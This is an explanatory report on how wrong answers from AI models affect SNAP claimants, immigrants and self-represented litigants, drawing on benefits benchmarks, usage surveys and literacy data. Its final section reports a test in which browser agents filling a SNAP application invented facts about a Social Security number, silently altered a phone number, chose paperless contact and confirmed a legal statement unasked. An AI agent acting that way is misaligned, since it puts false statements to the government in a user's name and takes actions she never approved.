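# How AI assistant errors affect people dealing with welfare, immigration and the courts

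## The systems, the people and the assistants

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about food benefits, immigration papers and court cases, including questions from people who cannot reach a caseworker or pay for a lawyer. Some of the answers are wrong. The harm a wrong answer does depends partly on the rules of the system and partly on whether the person catches the mistake before a deadline passes. People who have trouble reading or whose English is limited may be hurt most by these mistakes, though they may also benefit most from having an assistant.

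The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) is the main US food benefit and paid out roughly $95 billion in fiscal year 2025. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI models handle SNAP questions, includes this example: "My hours got cut—do I need to report that?" A 57-year-old cashier earning $8.50 an hour might ask this after her week goes from 25 hours to 15, which lowers her monthly pay by about $370.

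In Mississippi the answer is yes. The Mississippi Department of Human Services' *SNAP Rights and Responsibilities* tells households to report a change of more than $125 in gross earned income within 10 days. Alabama has a lighter system called simplified reporting, under which a household must report income that rises above 130% of the poverty level, according to the Alabama Department of Human Resources' *Simplified-Reporting Procedures for All Households*. The cashier's income has fallen, so the obvious answer for Alabama is no.

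The cashier has to report the drop in her hours because of a separate federal rule. SNAP limits how long many adults can collect benefits unless they work, train or volunteer for about 20 hours a week. Anyone subject to that time limit has to report a fall below 20 hours, even under simplified reporting, according to eCFR's *Certification of Eligible Households*, the government's online text of the SNAP regulations. Until July 2025 the limit stopped at age 54 and did not apply to the cashier. Congress then raised the age to 64 and added adults whose youngest child is between 14 and 17, according to the Food and Nutrition Service's guidance to state agencies, *SNAP Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025* (2025). An assistant that relies on older web pages would tell her that she has nothing to report, which was correct in 2024. In New York the new work rules began only on March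 1, 2026, and LawHelpNY, a legal information site, gave June as the month when people could start to lose benefits.

Even when she doesn't have to report a drop in income, she would probably want to, since lower income usually means a larger benefit. An assistant that correctly tells her she doesn't have to report it could therefore cost her money. The regulations give the example of a household that reports a $100 drop in income in May and gets a higher allotment in June.

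### Forms, deadlines and proof

An applicant can start a SNAP claim by filing a form with just a name, address and signature. The applicant then has an interview and must prove income and other facts with papers such as pay stubs and a lease. The state must normally send its decision within 30 days. Approval lasts for a fixed period, at most 12 months for most households, and then the household applies again. Under simplified reporting, most households approved for more than six months must also send a report partway through. If they miss it, the state mails a reminder that gives them 10 more days, and stops the benefit if they do not respond. This is a procedural denial, in which a household loses the benefit over a missed form, deadline or interview, whether or not it still qualifies. Someone who disagrees with a decision can ask for a hearing.

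The regulations require states using simplified reporting to give special help with the midway report to households that cannot complete it because every adult either does not speak English or lacks reading and writing skills. If even one adult can complete the form, the household is not entitled to this help.

An immigration application in the United States also depends largely on paperwork. The applicant files a form with US Citizenship and Immigration Services, usually pays a fee, and attaches evidence such as a marriage certificate or tax returns. Many applicants also give fingerprints and attend an interview. If the evidence seems insufficient, the agency may ask for more by a set date, and it can deny an applicant who misses that date without deciding whether she qualified. Applicants get no letter about some deadlines, such as the one that generally gives asylum seekers one year from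 arrival to apply. Deportation cases go before an immigration judge, who can order the removal of someone who doesn't attend.

In a civil court case, one side files a complaint and has it delivered to the other. In most courts, the defendant then has a fixed time to file a written answer, which in some eviction cases is only days. A defendant who does not answer risks a default judgment, in which the other side wins without the court weighing the defense. A tenant who answers has to bring proof that the court will accept, such as rent receipts or dated photographs of a broken boiler. A self-represented litigant, called pro se in the United States, does all of this without a lawyer.

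In welfare, immigration and the courts, a person with a good case can lose it because of a procedural mistake, so an assistant that gets a date wrong can do as much damage as one that gets eligibility wrong.

### Administrative burden

Administrative burden is the standard term for the difficulty people face in dealing with the state. *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) defines it as the experience of policy implementation as onerous, and divides it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. An earlier article, *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality?* (Herd and Moynihan, 2023), describes it as the negative encounters people have when they try to get and use benefits for which they are eligible.

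Learning costs are the work of finding out that a program exists and what it requires. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (Jo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites research from 2004 in which about half of the people eligible for SNAP wrongly believed that they did not qualify. Compliance costs are the time and effort spent on paperwork and proof. In June 2026, the Miami Herald reported that SNAP caseloads had fallen in every state. Joseph Llobrera of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group, told the paper that households now have to submit a "mountain of paperwork." Tighter eligibility rules took effect over the same period, so paperwork cannot account for the whole fall. Psychological costs are the stress and shame of dealing with a program. In the 2004 research, 27% of people who probably qualified but did not take part gave stigma as a barrier.

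An assistant could reduce all of these burdens. It can explain a rule when the office is closed, draft a letter to the agency, and spare the user an embarrassing conversation. It can also add to the burden, because the user has to judge whether its answers are right. Jo and colleagues found both effects when they interviewed ten people who had been rejected for SNAP at least once. But nine of the ten held a bachelor's or professional degree, and on average they rated their digital skills at 4 out of 5, so their experience is a poor guide to that of people who have trouble reading a rejection letter.

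### Low literacy, limited English and weak digital skills

Low literacy here means difficulty finding and using information in ordinary written text. The best recent measure is the Survey of Adult Skills, which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, ran in 31 countries and regions in 2022 and 2023. Interviewers tested people aged 16 to 65 at home, and the survey counts a score of 225 or lower out of 500 (Level 1 or below) as low proficiency. The US share was 28%, according to *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024) from NCES, the federal education statistics agency. There is no figure for the whole UK, but the *Survey of Adult Skills 2023 PIAAC National Report for England* gives England's share as 18%, against an OECD average of 26%.

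Most of these adults can read. An adult at Level 1 can find a fact on a single page of up to a few hundred words, as long as the question closely matches the text and the page has little distracting information. Longer texts with some distracting information are Level 2. Vals AI published a sample answer on how long unspent benefits stay on a Missouri benefit card. It has a table and half a dozen sections with headings, and it gives two possible rules without confirming which one Missouri uses. Checking an answer like that against other sources that may disagree looks like a Level 3 task, and only 44% of US adults score at Level 3 or above.

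These shares are uncertain because only 28% of the people approached in the United States and 38% in England took part. The OECD attached a medium level of caution to both countries' data. The US share rose from 19% in 2017, but the survey changed how it measures low proficiency between rounds, which may explain some of the rise.

Limited English proficiency is a different trait, although the two overlap. The usual US measure counts people who say they speak English less than "very well". By that measure, 47% of New York State's foreign-born residents, or about 2.2 million people, had limited English in 2024, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *State Language Data*. The measure covers only spoken English, so it doesn't show how well someone reads Spanish or Chinese.

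Most American adults with low literacy were born in the country. University of Hamburg's *Adults with low literacy skills in the United States* (2025), which puts the low-literacy share at 27%, finds that 67% of the group were born in the United States and 69% are native English speakers. The risk is still much higher for non-native speakers. The Hamburg figures imply that about half of them score at Level 1 or below, against 22% of native speakers. Some of that gap arises because the US figures measure literacy in English, so someone who reads Spanish perfectly well can fall in the bottom group. Kuhn, del Pozo Segura and colleagues (2026) report in *Survey of Adult Skills 2023 (PIAAC)* that people who learned English as an additional language are also overrepresented among adults with low skills in England.

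Weak digital skills are a separate problem. The national report for England treats having no everyday computer experience as a distinct trait, though one that goes along with low literacy. Each problem calls for different help. A good translation may be all the nurse needs, while a native speaker at Level 1 needs a shorter answer, perhaps read aloud. Neither would help much with the problem of a man who understands the rule but cannot upload his pay stub.

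### Three kinds of assistant

A general-purpose assistant is a public chatbot built for any subject, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. People can get answers from one without choosing to, because Google includes Gemini's answers in its search results. These assistants usually have access only to public information. In the Missouri example, according to the model's answer, it could not confirm the rule because the state's policy memos were behind a password.

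An official assistant is a chatbot that a government body or court offers to the public. For example, US Citizenship and Immigration Services has had a virtual assistant called Emma on its website since the 2010s. An agency can give its assistant internal manuals and local office procedures that outsiders cannot see, and Vals AI recommends doing so. Agencies also have duties that technology companies do not. Federal rules require state SNAP agencies to give "timely, accurate, and fair service", which arguably covers what their chatbots tell people.

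Agency staff use caseworker tools, and the claimant may never know the tools exist. Jo and colleagues note that earlier AI in benefits offices was mostly of this kind, and that it helped make decisions or predictions more than it answered questions. A trained caseworker has a chance to catch an error before it reaches anyone. If she misses it, the claimant receives it as the agency's own statement.

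Any of these assistants can run on the same model. The important differences are which documents the assistant has, who reads its answers, and who is accountable for them. For their interviews, Jo and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o Indiana's SNAP policy manual and told it to base its answers on the manual. A state official and the head of a nonprofit tried it and stressed that it should write at a fifth-grade reading level.

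### Expected loss per question

Accuracy alone does not settle how much harm an assistant does. A rough way to put the pieces together is:

expected loss per question = chance the answer is wrong × chance the user acts on it × chance it is not put right in time × cost

Each chance applies only to the cases that remain after the previous step, so the second is the chance that the user acts on an answer given that it is wrong. The numbers below are invented. Dana reads official letters easily, and Ray has low literacy. They use the same assistant, which is equally accurate for both.

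| Invented figures | Dana | Ray |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | 20% | 20% |
| User acts on the wrong answer | 50% | 80% |
| Mistake is not put right in time | 40% | 80% |
| Chance of a lasting mistake, per question | 0.04 | 0.128 |

If a lasting mistake costs either of them $300, the expected loss per question is $12 for Dana and $38.40 for Ray, or 3.2 times as much. In practice the cost may also differ, since $300 is a bigger loss to someone with no savings. The 20% is plausible. The best model on Vals AI's list in October 2026 missed 23% of the points that SNAP experts wanted in an answer, though a missing point does not always make the answer wrong.

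Under the formula, Ray's risk would fall to Dana's if the assistant's error rate for him dropped from 20% to 6.25%. It would fall by the same amount, with no change to the assistant, if someone helped him repair mistakes so that 25% of them lasted instead of 80%.

But the formula counts only the harm from the assistant's errors and ignores what the person would have done without it. If Ray would otherwise guess, and guess wrong half the time, his chance of a lasting mistake would be 0.32 without the assistant and 0.128 with it. If Dana would otherwise ask a friend at a legal aid office who is wrong 5% of the time, her chance would rise from 0.01 to 0.04 if she switched to the assistant. On these invented figures, the assistant's errors harm Ray more than three times as much as they harm Dana, but he is still the one who should use it. Whether real users are in Ray's position depends on what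 other help they can get.

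## Who asks an assistant, and what other help they have

Poorer and less educated Americans use AI assistants less than others. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February. Among lower-income adults, 41% said they used a chatbot, compared with 66% of upper-income adults. Lower-income meant below about $51,900 a year for a household of three. The gap by age was larger, with 66% of adults under 30 using chatbots and 23% of those 65 and older. One in five lower-income adults had heard nothing about chatbots.

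The gap by education is just as wide. Ford and Ford (2026), in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, analyzed answers from 7,209 people in the first US Census Bureau Household Pulse Survey that asked about AI. Use rose from 42% among people who never went to college to 80% among those with a graduate degree. Income explains only part of this difference. With income, age and other traits held constant, people with a bachelor's degree were still about 15 percentage points more likely to use AI than people with no college, roughly half the raw gap. However, the survey asked about use by anyone in the household, so a man who can't read well may count as a user because his daughter uses ChatGPT.

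Both surveys measure use for any purpose. The best evidence on legal questions comes from a UK paper, JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. JUSTICE, a legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the past two years, 233 (16%) had asked a chatbot about it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. Chatbot users were also more likely to be male and to have a job.

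JUSTICE does not break down its results by income, education or language. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take online surveys, so the sample probably has few people who struggle to read a screen. Seventy-seven users shared their conversations. Most of the topics JUSTICE lists are consumer, housing, work, debt and family problems, and neither welfare benefits nor immigration is among them.

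The only US figures on legal use of AI by income come from a law firm's marketing survey. In Stacker's *AI trust gap*, 29% of people earning under $50,000 rejected AI for any legal task, compared with 8% of those earning $150,000 or more. This evidence is weak and concerns attitudes more than behavior. The State Justice Institute, which supports US courts, wrote in a webinar notice that "many" self-represented litigants rely on AI tools, but gave no count.

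No survey appears to count how many people ask assistants about food benefits or immigration papers. None of the surveys above tested reading ability or reported use by English proficiency. Pew interviewed people in English and Spanish, and its figure for Asian adults covers only English speakers, so people who speak only Vietnamese, for example, are not counted.

### Less use, perhaps more reliance

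People with low literacy probably ask assistants fewer questions, judging by the education figures. Some want to ask but struggle to write a question. Propel, a company whose app shows people their SNAP balance, invited 40 recipients in San Diego to try its ideas, and its staff watched some of them use AI chat. Propel's *Voice by default* describes people typing and deleting, or turning to a child for help. "I don't know what to ask," participants told the staff. One person who wanted help with a service animal typed "food for pets" and got general information about low-income services for animals. Many who had struggled to type talked easily once they could use a microphone. Propel gives no counts, so this shows only that the problem exists, not how common it is.

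People who ask an assistant fewer questions are exposed to fewer wrong answers. In the invented example from the previous section, Ray, who has low literacy, ran 3.2 times Dana's risk of a lasting mistake per question. If he and Dana asked questions in proportion to their groups' usage rates of 42% and 80%, his total risk would still be 1.7 times hers. But that probably understates his exposure, because someone who lives on SNAP has far more questions about SNAP than a graduate who has never applied. People also come across AI answers without using a chatbot. Six in ten US adults told Pew they read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

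It is harder to establish whether these users depend more on the answer. In the UK sample, only 6% of chatbot users had used AI alone, and the average chatbot user drew on 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else with a dispute. The chatbot users were mostly people with the time and skills to look for help in several places. AARP, the US organization for older people, interviewed 14 SNAP and Medicaid enrollees in October 2025 and found that they preferred to get information in person or by mail. They mostly relied on state agencies, written materials and professionals they trusted. If that is typical, many claimants would turn to an assistant only after failing to reach a person, and they may then have nothing to check its answer against.

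### Phones, lawyers and websites

Reaching a person at a benefits office can be hard. Vals AI reports that phone waits at state SNAP offices routinely exceed an hour. In March 2026 the Massachusetts agency could not answer more than half of its calls, according to GBH's *With new federal rules, state is struggling to help people* (2026). Calls had risen by nearly a third in a year.

Human help can fail in the same way that an assistant does. Merideth Lively, a benefit recipient in Massachusetts, had a renewal interview in February with a supervisor who was filling in for her usual caseworker. The supervisor missed some of the information or got it wrong, and Lively lost the benefit. It took her two months to get it back, through phone calls, a faulty app and several office visits that lasted hours.

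Phone service can change quickly. In October 2025, people calling Connecticut's benefits agency with a simple question waited 43 minutes on average, and callers abandoned 48% of calls, CT Mirror (2026) reported. The agency then introduced a phone system that lets people ask for a callback. In its first ten days, the average wait fell to just under seven minutes at the nine locations that had it, and the abandonment rate fell to 22%. The service may be worse than these figures suggest. In July, *CT agency admits it hangs up on callers* (Bennett, 2026) described a disabled man who waited four hours for his callback. The average also understates the wait if it excludes calls that the agency cuts off.

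Going in person isn't always quicker. ABC15's *Glendale mom waits weeks for SNAP benefits* describes Monique Moody of Glendale, Arizona, who applied for SNAP on June 8, 2026 and had no decision by early August. When she went to the office, staff told her to expect a wait of at least three hours, and she stayed from 9:30 a.m. until about 3 p.m. Staffing may well get worse. Congress's 2025 budget law cuts the federal share of SNAP's administrative costs from 50% to 25%, and the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) reports that states are already freezing hiring or laying off staff.

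Legal help is even scarcer. The Legal Services Corporation (LSC) funds legal aid for Americans with incomes up to 125% of the poverty line, which is $41,250 for a family of four in 2026. The groups it funds turn away 49% of the eligible people who ask, according to its *LSC says $2 billion needed*. LSC's *The Justice Gap Report* (2022), based on a survey of about 5,000 adults, found that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems. That is a share of problems, not people, and it includes problems for which someone got some help but needed more. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it gives a fair picture of the help people had before AI assistants arrived.

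In immigration court, people may hire a lawyer, but the government generally doesn't provide one. Eagly, Shafer and Moulton (2025), in *Access to Counsel in Immigration Court, Revisited*, counted 16,976 lawyers and other representatives in fiscal year 2024. They handled cases for just over 1.4 million people, an average of more than 80 each, while almost 2.9 million people had no representative. Among people who found a representative, 64% avoided deportation. Some of that success may be because lawyers take the stronger cases.

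The share of pending cases without a lawyer was 69% in 2024, according to Eagly and colleagues, and 49% in August 2026, according to Vera Institute of Justice's *Immigration Court Legal Representation Dashboard*. The two figures are hard to compare because Vera counts a case as represented if a lawyer was ever on it, even one who has since left, and because the backlog has shrunk. Of the more than 700,000 people whom judges ordered removed in the year to August, 67% had no lawyer. People without lawyers have also lost some other help. Eagly and colleagues report that the Trump administration ended contracts with nonprofits that gave legal orientation sessions and ran help desks at immigration courts.

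Official websites fill little of this gap. *Invisible Barriers* (2025), a Rutgers University study, reviewed the SNAP websites of all 50 states and six territories. Eleven of the 56 sites had a chatbot, and only four of those chatbots supported Spanish. Only Montana's could screen a person for eligibility. The chatbots often misunderstood nuanced questions, especially in Spanish. The study doesn't measure everything a Spanish speaker can find, because a site without a chatbot may still have good Spanish pages.

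### What an assistant can add

An assistant could help most where people have the least other help. It answers at midnight and in Spanish, and it will explain the same letter five times. Much of what people want from it doesn't depend on knowing local rules. One participant in the JUSTICE study had a text from a bailiff and asked for a script to use on the phone. Another pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language". An assistant can do both well even if it would get a filing deadline wrong.

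Asking a chatbot is less private than it may feel, because the company gets a record of the question. Gottfried and colleagues found that about seven in ten Americans expect AI to make their personal information less secure. Someone without legal immigration status has more reason than most to worry about who might see that information.

The best evidence that AI assistants can help claimants comes from two small randomized tests in Propel's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits*. Propel estimates that about 200,000 of its 5 million monthly users miss an expected deposit, usually because of a paperwork problem. Many apply again, which restarts a 30-day clock, when sending in one late form or pay stub might have been enough.

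In the first test, about 1,300 Californians used a step-by-step web form that helped them find the cause and the likely fix. AI wrote the code for the form, but users didn't talk to a model. In the second test, held in spring 2025, about 1,000 people across the country used a chat assistant that combined a language model with a detailed written guide. When the assistant couldn't help, a member of Propel's staff contacted the person. 53% of the people offered the chat used it. One user began replying in Haitian Creole, and the assistant switched languages although nobody had designed it to.

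In both tests, people offered the tool got their benefits back sooner than the control group, and more of them did so in the same month. Propel calls the improvements "modest but meaningful" but gives no numbers. The company was testing its own product, and it did not report separate results for people with low literacy or limited English. The web form also helped, so some of the gain may come from catching the problem early and pointing people to the right form. These results are weak grounds for expecting the same gain when someone types the question into ChatGPT.

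No comparable trial seems to exist for self-represented litigants. JUSTICE plans follow-up interviews to find out whether people acted on the chatbot's answers and how their disputes turned out.

### Free and paid versions

Vals AI warns that many of the best models require paid subscriptions or high usage fees, so the people who most need good answers about SNAP may get worse ones. This is less of a concern than it was, because cheap models have nearly caught up. In October 2026, the top model on Vals AI's list, Claude Opus 5, scored 77% and cost $3.95 per test, while MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 68% and cost three cents. At that price, a company or state agency could afford to give free users a model almost as good as the best.

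Vals AI scores models, not subscription plans, so its list doesn't show what a free user of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini gets. A limit on messages could matter more than the choice of model, since letting models ask follow-up questions raised their scores by about 24 points on average. Speed is also a problem, because Claude Opus 5 took about 30 minutes per question, not much less than Connecticut's old phone wait. A company is also unlikely to provide that much computing for free.

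Free access can also be worse in other ways. Propel warns against putting voice features behind a paywall, since the people who most need to speak their questions are the least able to pay. It also cites Pew figures showing that about a third of adults in households earning under $30,000 have a smartphone but no home broadband. For them, a long spoken conversation may use up data they pay for.

### The help a person would really have had

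Like Ray and Dana, real users differ in the help they would otherwise have had. In the UK study, 34% of chatbot users had consulted a solicitor, compared with 45% of other people with a dispute. If the users who didn't consult a solicitor couldn't have afforded one, the chatbot left them better off, but if it persuaded them that they didn't need one, it may have left them worse off. Each explanation is probably true of some users, but a single survey can't separate them.

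Connecticut's phone figures allow a rough comparison between phoning and asking an assistant. Suppose, using invented figures, that a caseworker is right 90% of the time, an assistant is right 80% of the time, and callers who give up guess and are right half the time. When callers abandoned 48% of calls, people who relied on the phone would have got the right answer 71% of the time, so the assistant would have been the better choice. Once abandonment fell to 22%, they would have got it 81% of the time, slightly more often than with the assistant. On these numbers, improving the phone service helped callers as much as switching them all to an assistant would have.

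But the calculation covers only questions about the rules. People in Connecticut call with simple questions such as whether the agency has received their SNAP application, and a public chatbot can't look that up.

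## How often assistants are wrong about benefits

The Connecticut comparison assumed that an assistant is right 80% of the time. No published test measures that rate directly. The two largest tests of AI answers on benefits, one American and one British, give partial credit for incomplete answers, so their scores don't show how many people the answers would have misled.

For the American test, Public Benefits Bench, Vals AI assembled 459 SNAP questions from every state, Guam and the US Virgin Islands. It bases its published scores on a random 230 of them. Each question has about seven criteria for a reliable answer, which SNAP policy experts checked. One question is whether a one-time work bonus affects SNAP in Indiana. An AI model plays the client and gives details such as the size of the bonus only later in the conversation.

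In June 2026 Vals AI tested a dozen models in four ways, with these average scores:

| What the model could do | Criteria met | Out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Reply once, no web search | 28.2% | 2.0 |
| Reply once, with web search | 32.7% | 2.3 |
| Hold a conversation, no web search | 52.7% | 3.7 |
| Hold a conversation, with web search | 58.4% | 4.1 |

Web search alone added less than five points on average, and it made two models worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 57.2% in conversation without search and 53.8% with it. Conversation helped far more, probably because many criteria depend on facts that the opening question leaves out. So the 28.2% partly reflects how little information the client had given, and it doesn't mean that models have very little knowledge of SNAP.

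The size of the gain from conversation is uncertain. In the first version of the test, also from June, a single reply without search averaged 42.9%, and conversation added only about seven points, according to Vals AI. The models were nearly the same in both versions, so most of the difference must come from the test. The average with both conversation and search changed little, from 56.3% to 58.4%, so it is the safest of the four figures to rely on.

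Even that figure probably makes the answers many real users get look better than they are. In Vals AI's Missouri example about unspent benefits, the simulated client follows up by asking whether the model is sure, what counts as using the card, and how the notice will arrive. Someone who types one line and leaves gets something closer to the single reply.

### What a missed criterion means

A score of 60% means the answers met 60% of the criteria, not that 40% of the answers were false. Vals AI itself confused the two in June, when it took a top score of 71.7% to mean that people get incorrect answers nearly 30% of the time.

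The Missouri conversation scored 60%, meeting three of five criteria. One criterion was to state Missouri's rule that the state removes benefits 274 days after issuing them, even if the client is still using the card. The model couldn't confirm the rule, so it advised the client to assume the stricter possibility and spend each deposit within nine months. A client who took that advice would lose no benefits. Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM Eval* separates usefulness from accuracy, since an answer can be "not incorrect, but vague".

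A high score can also hide a serious mistake, because every criterion counts equally. Suppose an assistant told the 57-year-old cashier in Alabama about simplified reporting, the income limit and four other relevant points, but didn't tell her that she must report if her work falls below 20 hours a week. Its answer would meet six of the seven criteria, or 86%, and she could still lose her benefits. Vals AI says it would like to sort questions by their stakes in future versions.

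Scores have risen since June, when the best model in the four-way comparison scored 68.1%. Claude Opus 5 led the list in October with 76.93%, or about five and a half criteria out of seven. It was still first in November, according to Vals AI's *Vals Public Sector*. But newer models don't always score higher. GPT-6 Sol scored ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored six points below Claude Opus 5.

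### Local procedure, new rules and rules that interact

The SNAP experts who worked with Vals AI noticed that models struggle with questions whose answers depend on a particular office's procedures, such as how to rebook a missed interview or replace a benefit card. State websites and federal manuals often leave these procedures out, so a model can't find them by searching. A wrong answer can easily lead to a procedural denial.

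But the published averages don't show this pattern clearly. Models averaged 60.3% on questions about benefit cards and 59.9% on questions about interviews, both slightly above the overall average. They also did almost as well in states where counties or regions run SNAP (median 57.9%) as in states that run it centrally (59.9%). The experts may well be right about the answers they read, but the topic averages are too coarse to confirm it.

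Models also have trouble with recent rule changes, some more than others. Congress's 2025 law extended the work rules and changed which immigrants can get SNAP. Models averaged 59.6% on questions about work requirements and 51.7% on questions about citizenship and immigration status. Vals AI suspects that the work rules attracted much more public discussion, which the latest models may have learned from. If so, models will tend to be weakest on new rules that affect small groups, because people write less about those rules.

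Small, older models have the same difficulty. Ponak's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* describes a pilot test of 30 SNAP questions in which such models did well on basic income limits but struggled with the 2025 changes and with differences between federal and state rules. GPT-4.1 Mini, answering from memory, averaged about 40%.

Accuracy also drops when a question involves several rules. To work out whether a family qualifies, a model may have to decide who belongs to the household, which deductions apply and what the state's income limit is. If it got each of four such steps right 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all four right only 66% of the time. Accuracy averaged 54.8% on questions about income and 55.1% on questions about household composition. Supplying the rules may not be enough. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) found that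 models given the full text still made mistakes on exceptions to exceptions, although many of those errors disappeared within weeks and the company behind the paper sells an alternative.

Some of the most striking figures are based on few questions. Overpayments and fraud had the lowest average of any stage, 41.5%, but that stage had only six questions, so one question could move the average by up to 17 points. Denial and termination averaged 57.3% on 14 questions, which is limited evidence of how well assistants answer people who have just lost benefits. The two questions about certification periods averaged 86.1% in the current version of the test and 66.7% in the first.

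Vals AI concludes that a question's topic predicts its difficulty far better than the stage of the SNAP process does, because topic averages span more than 40 points. But most of that range comes from topics with fewer than 20 questions. The averages for the four larger topics span less than six points.

### Questions about UK government services

The British test has far more questions, though only some of them concern benefits. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) collected 2,781 pages from GOV.UK, the UK government's website. They had an AI model write questions and expected answers from those pages, in the style of posts on forums such as Reddit. The Open Data Institute, a UK nonprofit, led the project and announced the results in February 2026.

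The dataset, CitizenQuery-UK, has 22,066 questions on 16 subjects, from benefits to business tax. Majithia and colleagues tested seven models on 7,355 of them and four ChatGPT models on 500. The models answered from memory, without web search.

To score an answer, an AI model splits it into small claims and checks each one against the facts in the expected answer. Suppose the expected answer contains five facts and the model's reply makes eight claims, of which the expected answer supports four. Precision is the supported share of the claims, which is 4/8 or 50%. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of expected facts, which is 4/5 or 80%, and it can't exceed 100%. The score combines the two:

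score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.62

A model therefore loses points for leaving out expected facts and for adding unsupported claims. An unsupported claim may be true but missing from the expected answer, which averages only about 500 characters.

Average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. These are the results for four of the 11 models:

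| Model | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Declined to answer | Extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

The averages don't show how unevenly the models perform. ChatGPT 5.2 has a slightly lower mean than Gemini 3 Flash, but its typical answer is better and its failures are more complete. Its figures are consistent with about one answer in seven scoring near zero and the rest scoring about 0.95. A score near zero means that almost nothing in the answer matched the expected one, because it was either wrong or about something else. Claude 4.5 Haiku seems to fail completely much less often.

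Almost none of the models' responses were abstentions, meaning refusals or replies such as "I don't know". The highest rate for any model was 1.4%. The software that detects abstentions wrongly flags about 0.7% of ordinary answers as abstentions, so the true rate for most of the models could be zero. In its summary of the findings, the Open Data Institute argues that "no advice is better than bad advice". That is true for someone who would then phone an adviser and get through, but doubtful for someone like Ray, who would otherwise guess.

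All 11 models gave longer answers than GOV.UK's material called for, with between 5 and 17 extra claims on average. Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers were the longest, but it still had the highest mean score. For it to reach that score, the small model that checked the answers must have counted at least three-quarters of its claims as supported, on average, even though the expected answers were short. Some of the extra claims were probably repetition, but the checking model may also have counted unsupported claims as supported.

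People who have trouble reading need shorter answers, but shortening them tended to lower scores slightly. When Majithia and colleagues gave the models three sample answers to imitate, six of the 11 made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower, by at most 0.05. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, since a model that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to cover the expected facts. The models were also imitating samples, which is different from following a request for a short answer in plain words.

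The Open Data Institute published examples of wrong answers, including one about Guardian's Allowance, which helps people who care for a child whose parents have died. GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, answered that a carer qualifies only if she is the guardian of a child who has died, and that she can't claim if she receives other benefits for the child. Both statements are wrong. A reader might notice that the first makes no sense, but the second sounds like an ordinary benefit rule, so it could easily stop an eligible carer from applying.

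The model Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. American models make the same kind of mistake when they mix up state and federal rules. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the quality of answers varied most on specialised or less common questions.

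These models are older than most on Vals AI's October list, and current assistants can usually search the web. The British scores are therefore better evidence of how models fail than of how often people get wrong answers today.

### How one missing fact changes the answer

Some answers are wrong even though every rule they state is correct. Suppose Ruth, who receives SNAP, asks an assistant, "I'm over 60 and not working. Do I have to follow the work rules?" The assistant replies that SNAP's general work requirements end at 60, so she doesn't have to. It is right about the general requirements, but the time limit that affected the cashier is a separate rule, which now applies through age 64, as Ponak points out.

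Ruth didn't mention her exact age or her health, and the right answer depends on both. The assistant's answer is right if she is 66. If she is 62, it is wrong, and she could lose her benefits because she isn't working enough hours, unless she is medically unfit for work. In that case she is exempt, though she may have to prove it.

An assistant can deal with this by asking Ruth how old she is and whether a health problem keeps her from working. It can also give one answer for people aged 60 to 64 and another for people aged 65 and over. Giving both answers protects her even if she never replies, but she has more to read and has to work out which one applies to her.

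Qwen3-32B made this mistake in the British test when it told a small charity to follow the standard Self Assessment tax deadline without asking about its legal form. According to the Open Data Institute, a charity's legal form affects which return it has to file and when the return is due.

### When the assistant fills in the form

If an AI agent guesses at a missing fact when filling in an application, the guess becomes a statement to the government. For *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?*, Propel staff asked ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork, which can operate a web browser, to complete online applications in California and Florida for an invented applicant. The staff told the agents not to submit anything. Propel describes the test as exploratory, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

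Both agents found the official websites and entered most of Jane's details correctly. When a form asked for information the staff hadn't provided, the agents usually guessed. Propel considered many of the guesses statistically reasonable, but some were about facts that affect eligibility or the size of the benefit.

Neither agent had Jane's Social Security number. ChatGPT wrote that she didn't have one and would provide it later, while Claude wrote that she had applied for one and was waiting for it. Nobody had told them either thing. Propel thinks the agents had conflicting goals of finishing the job and avoiding sensitive data. They could have avoided a false statement by leaving the question blank or asking Jane.

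Jane's phone number had an extra digit because of a typing mistake. Both agents entered the first ten digits, even though Claude had noticed the problem. If the agency called that number to interview a real applicant, it wouldn't reach her, and she could lose her claim over a missed interview. Both agents also chose paperless communication without asking, which could cause someone who rarely checks email to miss a deadline.

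Both then ticked the box confirming that Jane had read the legal statement. A user sees a chat assistant's wrong answer before acting on it, but a real applicant using an agent could submit false information that she has never read. To catch the errors, she would need to check every page of the finished form, and someone with low literacy may be using an agent because she finds the form hard to read.

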